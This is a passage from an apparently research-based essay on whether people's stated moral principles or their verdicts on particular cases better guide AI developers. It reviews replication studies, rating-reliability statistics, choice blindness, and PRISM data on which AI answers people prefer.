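| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Place | Moving to a home near the participant's city or a distant one | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Social | Imagining a person similar or dissimilar to oneself | −0.27 | none | 0.006 |
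| Likelihood | A 95 or 5 per cent chance of helping a friend move | 0.03 | none | 0.03 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen person in the distant group would score higher than one in the close group about 74 per cent of the time. The figure is 52 per cent for an effect of 0.08 and 50 per cent for no effect. Across 19 activities, people who imagined next year chose the abstract description only a third of a time more, on average, than the close group. The effects for place and likelihood were so small that they could be due to chance.

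The original experiments on time and place had 32 and 68 participants. An experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Small experiments tend to detect an effect only when chance has exaggerated it, so if journals publish mainly the successes, the published effects will be far too large.

The social result went in the wrong direction because the abstract descriptions sounded more positive. Separate raters scored them 0.75 standard deviations higher on average. Participants tended to choose flattering descriptions for a person like themselves, which raised the number of abstract choices in the close group. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, the effect disappeared. A reviewer had warned them about this problem before the study began, but they had concluded from an earlier experiment's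 data that it was minor.

Other evidence also suggests that the early literature overstated the theory's effects. Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of earlier experiments that put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero after correcting for bias. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports attempts to replicate 20 randomly selected published studies, with 6,513 participants in total, of which 19 failed. *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a statistical critique from Replication Index, had predicted that Calderon and colleagues' project would find effects below 0.2, arguing that questionable research practices could explain the published successes.

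### What the critics dispute

Two published commentaries question the study. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and says that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the study's language, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also calls the descriptions of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with positive wording. It reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both found an effect for time.

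Some of these criticisms have merit. About 17 per cent of participants failed a question about what they had just read. Leaving them out hardly changed the results, although the effect for time, still 0.08, could then be due to chance. Calderon and colleagues found no sign of differences between languages or countries, whereas poor translations should have weakened the effects in some languages more than in others. The descriptions of distance were probably not weak either, because people rated the distant versions as much more distant, by between 0.98 and 1.98 standard deviations. The critics object that these ratings did not check the actual descriptions. Each participant rated a description worded as closely as possible to one from an experiment they had not taken part in, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of how distant the activities seemed to the people who chose between descriptions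 of them.

The two sides disagree mainly about the size of time's effect, since Calderon and colleagues also found one. The effect would have to be fairly large and consistent to justify a developer changing the results of a consultation.

The other commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, but it mainly proposes that researchers stop asking whether the theory has succeeded or failed and consider how to revise it as evidence accumulates. Measurement is a problem for both sides. Choosing between a purpose and a method captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction, but most of the alternatives are worse. *Validating Measures of Mental Abstraction* tested seven measures on 2,225 people instructed to think in either abstract or concrete terms. Only two, including the one that Calderon and colleagues used,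 clearly detected the difference.

Even if the critics are wrong on every point, the study does not show that people give the same moral answers to abstract and concrete questions. Its participants made no moral judgments, and the experiments varied how distant an activity was, not how abstractly the question described it. Calderon and colleagues say that they did not study the effects of distance on behaviour and other judgments. Nichols and Knobe did vary the description, asking about responsibility either in general or in Bill's case, and their result does not depend on construal-level theory. The new findings therefore cast doubt on one explanation of the gap between principles and verdicts, but not on the existence of the gap.

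Psychological distance could also affect moral judgment without making it harsher or milder on average. In an experiment in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants who were psychologically far from a man and those who were near him judged him about equally responsible for an act overall. But whether he had the broader goal in mind changed the far group's average rating by 1.8 points and the near group's by only 0.8. If that result holds up, a developer who compared only the overall averages would miss a change in what people considered important.

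### Emotional responses to identified people

Emotional explanations rely on identifiability rather than distance. People react more strongly to an identified person, an effect the Brazilian researchers tried to isolate by adding names such as Maria's. When that person needs help, psychologists often call this the identifiable victim effect. Bystranowski and colleagues describe early experiments in which a first name, a portrait or even a random identification number increased donations to someone in need. Identification can also make people less willing to help and more willing to punish when they blame the person for a bad act.

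The effect on donations may be less reliable than these experiments suggest. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known experiment and found no difference between donations to identified and statistical victims. Participants in the original experiment gave real money, but the donations in the repeat were hypothetical, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on real donations. Participants in a consultation don't give up money either, though, so the hypothetical version may be the closer comparison.

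Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut studied identifiability in civil disputes. Bystranowski and colleagues report that undergraduates in the study chose one of five remedies, ranging from most lenient to most burdensome for the person who had caused the harm. Students acting as policy-makers read a general description and chose a remedy for all future cases of that type. Those acting as decision-makers read a detailed account of one dispute, including the parties' names, and were consistently more lenient.

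This resembles a developer's problem, because a rubric item is a policy and a verdict is a decision about one case. But sympathy for a named person is only one possible reason for the leniency. The decision-makers also had more detail, and their decision applied to only one dispute, so they lacked a policy-maker's reason to be strict, which is that a burdensome remedy may discourage people from causing harm in future. To separate these influences, an experimenter could give everyone the same detailed case, vary whether it includes names, and separately vary whether the remedy applies to that case or to all similar ones.

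Experiments in which every participant judges a particular case give better evidence that feelings affect verdicts. Spamann and Klöhn asked professional judges to apply a precedent, and found that the judges' sympathy or dislike for the defendant affected how they applied it. All the judges were deciding a concrete case, so a difference in abstraction can't explain this. The finding shows that irrelevant facts about a person can bias a verdict, but not how much of the gap between principles and verdicts is due to such bias.

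Other results suggest that emotion does not fully explain the effect of wording. Strand and colleagues found that concrete wording changed support for two principles of health care, although neither the abstract nor the concrete version described an individual patient. Empathy was linked to the shift in judgment from abstract to concrete versions in the Brazilian legal experiments but not in the Polish ones. Adding names to cases that were already detailed had inconsistent effects in Poland, raising support for setting aside two of the rules but lowering support for restricting the man's choice in the dignity problem.

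Cognitive explanations attribute the gap to different kinds of thinking rather than stronger feelings. Bystranowski and colleagues describe one proposal, that people answer abstract questions from general knowledge but rely more on memories of events when judging a concrete act. A participant might know in general that adults may take risks, but remember an uncle who ignored chest pains and died. Both kinds of memory contain useful information, so this explanation gives a developer no reason to prefer the principle or the verdict. It is also compatible with an emotional explanation, since remembering the uncle would be upsetting.

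Even if emotion causes the gap, the verdicts could still be right. Someone who feels alarmed about the man with chest pains has noticed that he may be dying, and a calmer participant who overlooked this would be a worse judge. Bystranowski and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume a person's identifiability has no moral importance in itself, though some dispute this. Philosophers who study the difference between abstract and concrete questions have mostly not said which answers are better. A developer therefore has a reasonable case for removing the influence of a name, but not of every detail that arouses feeling.

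### Adjusting a consultation

These findings don't justify a fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from support for a verdict because the case was vivid, or discounting a principle because it was abstract. Concrete thinking made people harsher in some experiments and milder in others, and names moved opinion in both directions. The hypothetical correction to the vote on Anna's climb would require an effect that is stable across cases, and nobody has found one.

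Organisers can still leave names and portraits out of cases, unless those details matter to the answer. Doing so has no downside, even if the effect is small. To find out whether such details affect their own participants, organisers can show them to a random half. The chest pains should stay in the description however strongly people react to them, because they are the reason to call an ambulance.

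Organisers should also tell participants who judge cases that their verdicts may shape answers to many other users. Otherwise these participants may decide only the case in front of them while those who vote on principles set a policy, and the two groups will be answering different questions. Nobody has shown that this instruction would narrow the gap between the groups' answers, so organisers could give it to half the participants who judge cases and compare the results.

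A consultation could easily have the same problem with positive wording as Calderon and colleagues' study. "Respect the user's autonomy" sounds admirable, whereas "give a man with chest pains only advice on sleep" sounds callous, and people may respond partly to the tone. Before attributing a difference to abstraction, organisers can have separate raters score how attractive each statement sounds, and reword statements whose scores are far apart. They should not soften the second statement so much that it hides the danger to the man.

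Organisers who want people's reasons should ask for them after the verdict, as Hitzig and colleagues did, because asking "why" first may bring excuses to mind. They should also ask what participants themselves think is right rather than what most people would accept, since the experiments on viewpoint suggest that the answers can differ.

Organisers have little reason to ask participants to imagine that an AI system will be in use tomorrow instead of next year, or in their own city instead of a distant one. Calderon and colleagues found that such changes hardly affect how abstractly people think, and the combined data from Israel, the United States and Serbia showed no overall effect of time on moral judgment. Organisers would do better to use the time for more cases.

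## Which judgments are more reliable

More cases help because a single verdict is a poor measurement. A participant who judges the case of the man with chest pains on Friday evening may answer differently on Monday morning even if her values haven't changed, and the same is true of her vote on a principle. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. When reliability is low, a principle and a verdict that are consistent in a person's settled opinion will often conflict in her recorded answers.

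Suppose everyone in a sample believes that an AI should respect autonomy and accepts the answer that autonomy favours in a particular case. Through misreading or carelessness, 10 per cent give the wrong answer about the principle and 20 per cent, independently, give the wrong verdict on the case. The 26 per cent who make exactly one of these mistakes (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) would appear to a researcher to contradict themselves, although their beliefs are consistent.

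Random slips can't explain every gap between the principles people endorse and their verdicts on cases. Slips pull a percentage towards 50 but not past it, because people who tick boxes at random split evenly. They therefore can't alone explain why 75.8 per cent of Prothro and Grigg's better-educated Ann Arbor voters wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

### What noise does to a correlation

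In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much random error weakens the correlation between two measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Random errors add to the variation in each set of scores but not to what the two sets have in common, so they shrink the correlation. Suppose people's support for autonomy as a principle has a true correlation of 0.8 with their readiness to choose answers that respect it. If the question about the principle has a reliability of 0.6 and the verdict 0.5, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.44. Support for the principle will seem to account for 19 per cent of the variation in people's readiness to choose such answers, when it really accounts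 for 64 per cent.

A developer who knows both reliabilities can reverse the calculation and recover the correlation of 0.8, but guessing them is risky. If she put the reliability of the principle at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be above 1, which is impossible. A smaller mistake would give a wrong but believable answer.

The better remedy is to collect more judgments. Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of an average of k judgments that each have reliability r:

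reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If each verdict has a reliability of only 0.2, the average of twenty has a reliability of 4 ÷ 4.8, or 0.83. In the example above, the observed correlation with the principle would be 0.28 for one such verdict and 0.57 for the average of twenty. Weigel and Newman's correlations between environmental attitudes and behaviour rose by about as much when they combined several activities.

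Whether principles or verdicts are more reliable depends partly on how many of each a developer collects. Six verdicts that each have a reliability of 0.2 are together as reliable as one question about a principle with a reliability of 0.6. This calculation assumes that all the verdicts measure the same attitude and that their errors are independent. Averaging twenty verdicts about autonomy, fairness and tone would not give a good measure of anyone's commitment to autonomy.

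### How consistently people rate AI answers

These reliabilities are invented. Real ones for AI preference data are scarce because few datasets ask anyone the same question twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two datasets that happened to contain repeated and similar items. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the first, PRISM, participants described their values and scored models' answers out of 100. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The PluriHarms ratings are therefore verdicts on users' requests, not on an AI's answers.

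Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report two rates at the same similarity threshold, 20 per cent of 683 pairs in the main text and 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs in an appendix. Both rates are imperfect measures of noise. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main text's figure, 71 involved answers that were not identical, and a consistent person may score different answers differently.

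That leaves 65 pairs with the same prompt and answer, 44 of which also came from the same model. In these 44, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 because the scores differed, so these pairs can't show how often people give the same answer the same score. The sample also has little to do with values. Eighteen of the pairs were greetings, thanks and the like, eight were factual questions, and only four touched on a contested moral or political matter, such as whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. People may score greetings erratically because they care less about them than about a man who may be dying.

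PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but it does contain three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues regarded as equivalent:

| What both requests ask for | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| How to manipulate boron in a nuclear reactor and override its safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its security weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
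| Where executives at Goldman Sachs studied, or what | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. It is hard to defend both scores, but some of the smaller differences may be reasonable. For example, only one of the two security requests says that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

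### Whether inconsistent raters are also more lenient

Noise that is unrelated to people's opinions is a nuisance, but it doesn't favour either side. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms does. They sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings

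The half of the raters with lower ratios rated the requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the half with higher ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise this as a 13-point shift from filtering out the inconsistent raters. But if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

A high ratio need not mean that a rater is unreliable, either. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm. A rater who gives 100 to every request that mentions children will vary less within that theme than one who separates innocent questions about children from sinister ones, but the second rater may be the better judge. The finding that consistent raters are stricter may therefore partly reflect the lower variance of people who condemn a whole subject.

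Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time and classifying a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's classification for 18.6 per cent of requests. But their appendix lists 17 flips among the 150 requests (11 per cent) when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 flips when they came from the less consistent half. Only the combined count, 28 of 150, is close to 18.6 per cent.

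Even 11 per cent would matter to a developer, but Li and colleagues chose requests on which people were likely to disagree. About 64 per cent came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a few votes can change the majority, so ordinary conversations would presumably produce fewer flips. No one has shown that a model trained only on the more consistent raters behaves better, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

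Their most useful proposal is a cheap way to measure reliability directly. A developer could show each rater 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between. For a task with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeating some of the principles would be sensible too, because people may not answer those more consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many Americans gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions months apart.

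### When an earlier case changes the verdict

Repeating an item shows how much a verdict varies when the question stays the same. A verdict may also change because of what the participant read just before. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports five studies with 1,023 participants. The first three, with 709 participants, tested the effect of an earlier case.

In the first study, participants imagined they were a judge ruling on a patient's request to end his life in the hospital so that his organs could save two other people. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. 62 per cent of participants allowed the request of the patient with multiple sclerosis when his case came first, but only 39 per cent did when it came second. Most participants refused the patient with depression in either order.

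In the other two studies, starving sailors on a lifeboat kill and eat one of the crew. Participants were more lenient when the captain had lost a draw of lots than when the captain and mate had secretly chosen the apprentice. Judging the captain's death first made participants harsher about the apprentice's, raising convictions from 71 to 82 per cent in the second study and from 71 to 92 per cent in the third. The increase in the second study could just about be chance, but the one in the third could not.

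Missing information probably doesn't explain most of the change in verdicts. A defender of verdicts might say that the earlier case showed participants a fairer way for the sailors to choose, drawing lots, and so may have helped them judge the murder of the apprentice better. The third study tested this by having a prosecutor point out the alternative to some participants. The conviction rate in that group was 75 per cent, hardly more than the 71 per cent among people who had read only about the apprentice. Being told about drawing lots had much less effect than judging a case that included it.

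Participants' answers gave little support to the idea that AI systems should treat like cases alike. In the second study, they had to choose which of two statements better reflected their view. 88 per cent chose "each legal case should be decided on its own merits", and only 12 per cent chose treating similar cases the same. The two statements are compatible, so the forced choice exaggerates the opposition between them. But the result does suggest that philosophers and lawyers are more committed to consistency across cases than the public is.

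Randomising the order wouldn't reveal what people really think, and it wouldn't have settled the philosophers' views on double effect either. Across both orders in the first study, 100 of 199 participants allowed the request of the patient with multiple sclerosis, but a clear majority was for allowing it in one order and a clear majority was against in the other.

### Defending answers they never gave

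People could sometimes misreport their opinions and still know what they think. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a magic trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated applications of those principles to current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

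The statements were on a slip of paper that covered reversed versions of two of them. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and stayed there, exposing the reversed statements. The experimenter then asked the participant to turn back to the page, read some answers aloud and explain them. The participant's ratings had not changed, but someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding mass surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

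Participants noticed the reversal at the time, or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, in 44 per cent of trials with principles and 50 per cent of trials with current issues. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged unanimously that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals more often when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

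Researchers have replicated this effect, known as choice blindness, in a variety of domains (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*). The effect is not a measure of reliability in Spearman's sense. Participants had good reason to trust what seemed to be their own handwriting on their own form, and they might have given exactly the same ratings if Hall and colleagues had simply asked again a week later.

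The experiment allows a rare comparison between general and specific moral statements. People immediately caught reversals of current issues in 49 per cent of trials and reversals of principles in 34 per cent. Hall and colleagues traced this difference to politically active participants, and found no difference once they accounted for political activity. They had expected people to hold abstract principles less firmly, but their data support neither that expectation nor the opposite one, that people know their principles better than their opinions on particular questions. The "issues" were still policies, however, so nobody judged a case about a described person.

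A participant who argues for both sides may also have reasons for both. One of the reversed principles concerned whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Most people can think of a reason for either answer, and someone with pro tanto principles will sincerely believe that the considerations on both sides count. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect openness to change as well as weak opinions.

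Either way, a fluent explanation of a verdict is poor evidence that the writer had a settled view beforehand, because participants in Hall and colleagues' study explained views they had just rejected. But the criteria that CoVal's participants gave after ranking answers helped predict other people's choices, so they can't all have been made up.

### Hanson's case for simple principles

If verdicts are noisy, perhaps developers should trust them less and rely on a few simple rules. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument about ethics in general. *Why Health Is Not Special* (Hanson, 2002) compares the search for reflective equilibrium to drawing a curve through points on a graph. The points are people's intuitions about cases, and the curve is a set of principles. A wiggly curve can pass through every point, but if the points contain errors, it will follow those errors. Someone who expects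 larger errors should therefore draw a smoother curve, which means choosing simpler principles.

Hanson's version of this is Bayesian. It scores each set of principles by multiplying how probable the intuitions would be if the principles were true by how plausible the principles were before anyone looked at the intuitions. The set with the highest score is best. Simple principles usually start out more plausible.

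An invented example shows how noise in the verdicts affects the result. Suppose that "do as the user asks" fits seven out of ten verdicts, and that the same rule with an exception for risk to life fits nine. Before seeing the verdicts, a developer thinks the simple rule is ten times as likely to be right. If each verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, each additional match multiplies the odds in favour of the rule with the exception by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Its two additional matches multiply them by 81, making it about eight times as likely as the simple rule. If the chance of error is 40 per cent, each additional match multiplies the odds by only 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Two matches multiply them by 2.25, so the simple rule remains more than four times as likely.

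Hanson thinks some intuitions are more doubtful than others. He looks for two signs of error, an arbitrary historical origin and a hidden bias toward the person who has the intuition or that person's group. He thinks intuitions about health care show both, because people evolved to care for the sick partly to show loyalty to allies. He would therefore set those intuitions aside, find principles that fit better-founded intuitions on other subjects, and apply those principles to health.

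In a later blog post, *Minimal Morality* (2009), Hanson argued that moral intuitions are very noisy, because they depend on how a situation is described and vary between people and cultures. The simplest pattern he could find in them was that it is usually fine for people to do what they want if nobody else cares, as when they pick up a dropped pencil or scratch an itch. A reader replied that these are hardly moral cases, so it is odd to build a moral principle on them. In a comment on Econlib (2009), Hanson wrote that he didn't mean to be very confident in the rule and was just less confident in most intuitions about specific cases.

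### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Hanson is right that someone with a few noisy verdicts should not build an elaborate rule on them, but noise favours simple principles only while data are scarce. Suppose the developer in the example collects 100 verdicts instead of ten, and the rules match them at the same rates as before, 70 for the simple rule and 90 for the rule with the exception. Even if each of the 20 additional matches multiplies the odds in favour of the rule with the exception by only 1.5, together they multiply them by more than 3,000, which far outweighs the simple rule's initial advantage of ten to one. The Spearman-Brown formula also implies that the average of enough unreliable verdicts is reliable, and developers can collect thousands of verdicts.

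Both calculations depend on errors being independent. If n people judge a case, and they share a bias as well as making random errors of their own, the typical error of their average is

typical error = √(bias² + random error² ÷ n)

If people share a bias of 15 points and their random errors are typically 30 points, one person's rating is off by about 34 points. The average of 100 people's ratings is off by 15.3, and the average of 10,000 is still off by 15. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the bias, because people misled by a word today will probably be misled by it again next month, which makes their wrong answers consistent.

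PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error. More than a fifth of raters scored the two security requests over 30 points apart, but they disagreed about which deserved the higher score, and the averages differ by only 1.1 points. About the same share of raters scored the two reactor requests that far apart, but those averages differ by 14.9 points. If the requests in each pair are equivalent, averaging removed nearly all the error from the security ratings but left a large shared error in at least one of the reactor ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue against expecting inconsistencies to cancel out in a large dataset.

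Some disagreement between people is not error, though Hanson's blog post tends to assume it is. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful, and that more educated people rated them as less harmful. Such traits explained only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings by themselves, or 7 per cent with interactions between them included, so much of the rest could be noise. But someone who has suffered abuse may know something about harm that others don't, and a rule that smooths away her verdicts loses that knowledge.

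Simple principles can't correct a shared bias, because a developer who fits a rule to biased verdicts builds the bias into the rule. They can also introduce new errors. "Do as the user asks" gives the wrong answer for the man with chest pains, and for anyone else who asks about something less important during an emergency. These errors run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across users. A panel with noisy verdicts that usually recommends an ambulance would do better.

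Hanson's remedy for suspect intuitions has the same weakness. A developer who distrusts people's alarm about medical cases could fit a rule to cases that alarm them less, such as the letter of resignation, and extend it to medicine. That works if medicine resembles the other subjects, but if it differs in some way that matters, the rule will be wrong about medicine throughout, and the developer will have discarded the verdicts that could have revealed the error. A simple rule also still requires judgment. Hanson's minimal rule favours getting people what they want, but the man with chest pains wants to sleep and presumably also wants to live, and the rule doesn't settle which desire the chatbot should act on.

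The argument also does little to support using endorsed principles as the standard. Hanson arrives at his principles by fitting them to intuitions about cases and weighing their prior plausibility, not by popular vote. People's endorsements can be as noisy as their verdicts, and organisers often collect only one endorsement per person for each principle.

To find a shared bias, a developer has to vary whatever might cause it, by wording the same request in several ways, changing the order of the cases, and comparing groups of participants with different interests at stake. About 90 ratings of only one of the reactor requests would not have shown that another wording would move the average by 15 points.

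## Whether stated principles predict which AI answers people prefer

Most of the evidence so far comes from voters, judges, philosophers and people choosing between gambles. PRISM, the source of Bell and colleagues' general principles, was the first dataset that its creators knew of to link people's detailed survey responses to their own ratings of AI answers.

### How PRISM links principles to ratings

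Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in November and December 2023, recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries through a website for paid research. Before talking to any model, participants used a slider to show how far they agreed that it is important for an AI to give factual and informative answers. Other sliders asked about answers that are helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, or in line with the participant's own values. The software recorded each position as a number from 0 to 100, which participants did not see. Participants also described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave.

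Participants then held up to six or seven conversations, some about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. In each one, up to four of 21 language models answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite opening answer on the same seven qualities, and rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

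The survey answers correlated only weakly with these later ratings of qualities. Kirk and colleagues suggested this may be because people find it hard to state preferences in general, or because they say what they think the researchers want to hear. They also suggested that someone who cares about safety may have found none of the answers safe, or may never have raised a subject where safety was at stake.

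### What people rewarded

Chen and colleagues analyzed the answers themselves, using 29,347 opening answers from 7,978 conversations with 1,396 participants. They compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt. If a participant gives four answers 90, 80, 70 and 40, the analysis uses each score's distance from her average of 70, which removes the effect of her being a generous rater or asking an easy question. They also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest scores were 52 points apart.

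Software measured 12 features of each answer's text, seven of them as proxies for the qualities in the survey. For example, it estimated factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, safety by counting phrases such as "be careful", and helpfulness by estimating how close the answer was in meaning to the prompt. The other five, which had no counterpart in the survey, were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise or reassurance for the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

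Length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features held constant. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.14. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven that served as proxies for surveyed qualities.

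| Quality | Average importance in the survey | Average importance in choosing an answer | Rating points per standard deviation of the text measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 | 3.69 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 | −0.51 |
| Good writing | 86.8 | 82.6 | 1.58 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 | 0.05 |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 0.65 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 | −0.07 |
| Participant's own values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 0.83 |

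On average, the reasons people gave for their choices matched their survey answers. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing ranked highest in both, followed by safety. The ratings matched the survey less well. Factuality ranked second in the survey, but the text measure of factuality had the lowest reward of the seven measures.

Even a perfect match between averages would not show that any individual's principles predict her choices. Suppose half the participants say safety matters most but prefer the more helpful answers, while the other half do the reverse. The averages would agree even though no participant's choices matched her stated priority.

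### Principles that agree with the average choice

A developer who wants one rubric for all users may still care about averages. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 185 principles matched human choices in 1,800 conversations from five datasets, including PRISM. For each principle, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, picked the one of two answers that fitted it better. This counted as a match if people had also preferred that answer.

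The average match was 57.8 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Principles about caring for other people did best, at about 62 per cent, and principles of caution about medical or financial advice did worst, at about 51. In conversations where the aim was to be helpful, the instruction to choose "the better answer" scored 68.5 per cent. That instruction names no value, so its score mostly reflects the model's general judgment of quality. A principle of respect for cultures scored 65.6 per cent in the same conversations, though presumably few of them were about culture. The model probably judged general quality when a principle was irrelevant, which would inflate the scores of some principles.

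Positively worded principles matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones. The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher, which would raise a match rate of 55 per cent to about 61 per cent. Principles about actions did slightly better than principles about traits. Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrate the effect of wording with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", two phrases that mean the same thing. The people who made the choices never saw the principles, so any effect of wording alone must come from how the model interpreted them. The positive and negative principles also covered different subjects, which could explain some of the difference.

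Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights agreed best with people's choices, and those about neutrality and caution agreed worst, but the pattern changed when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained models on principles from Anthropic's constitution. The trained models improved on the original mainly in following specific cautions, such as avoiding aggression or medical advice. On several principles about ethics and humanity, the judge, Llama-3-8B, picked the original model's answers about three times in four. A principle can therefore predict people's choices well and still be hard to train into a model, at least with this method and this judge.

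### Whether individuals reward what they say matters

To test individuals, Chen and colleagues let the reward for each quality depend on the person's stated priorities:

difference in rating = (average reward + extra reward × person's priority) × difference in the quality

A person's priority for a quality is how far above or below her own average she placed it in the survey. The extra reward is positive if people who give a quality higher priority also reward it more.

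With the text measures, the extra reward averaged only 0.09 points across the seven qualities, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Randomly swapping priorities among participants did not produce reliably worse results. Helpfulness showed the clearest sign of a link, with an extra reward of 0.69. A participant who put helpfulness one standard deviation above her own average would give about 4.4 extra points to an answer that was one standard deviation more relevant, compared with 3.0 from someone who put helpfulness one standard deviation below. With seven tests, that result could be chance, but a version using people's unadjusted survey scores held up.

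The link was stronger when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with each model's reputation. They based reputation on half the participants' ratings of how safe, factual or creative each model's answers had been, then tested whether the other half gave higher ratings to models with good reputations for the qualities they prioritized. The difference averaged 0.93 points. It averaged −0.06 when the researchers mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing a priority for safety with a reputation for creativity. So people who care relatively more about safety tend to give higher ratings to models that strangers consider safe.

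This is good evidence that people's stated priorities are related to which answers they prefer, but it is less useful for validating a rubric. The reputations were highly correlated (0.92 on average), and the extra reward fell to 0.29 after the researchers removed what the reputations had in common. Reputations also describe whole models, whereas a rubric has to score individual answers. If one model writes two answers to the man with chest pains, its reputation for safety is the same for both.

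More specific statements better predicted how much people rewarded length. Participants wrote comments after each conversation, and software detected that 24 per cent of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7 per cent for shorter ones. People whose comments on their other conversations leaned towards shorter answers rewarded length less, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation more of such requests. The link remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities had no detectable link with the reward for length. The software detected only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits Ajzen and Fishbein's view that attitudes predict behaviour best when both concern the same thing.

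### Predicting new choices

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a person's priorities help predict which of two answers they will prefer in a conversation not used to fit the statistical model. A model that makes the same predictions for everyone identified the preferred answer in 65.8 per cent of pairs. The table lists the effect of adding different kinds of information or using a better statistical model.

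| Change to the prediction | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add survey priorities, combined with text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add survey priorities, combined with model reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add the person's own description of how an AI should behave | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add comments on other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
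| Add the person's past ratings of each model | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
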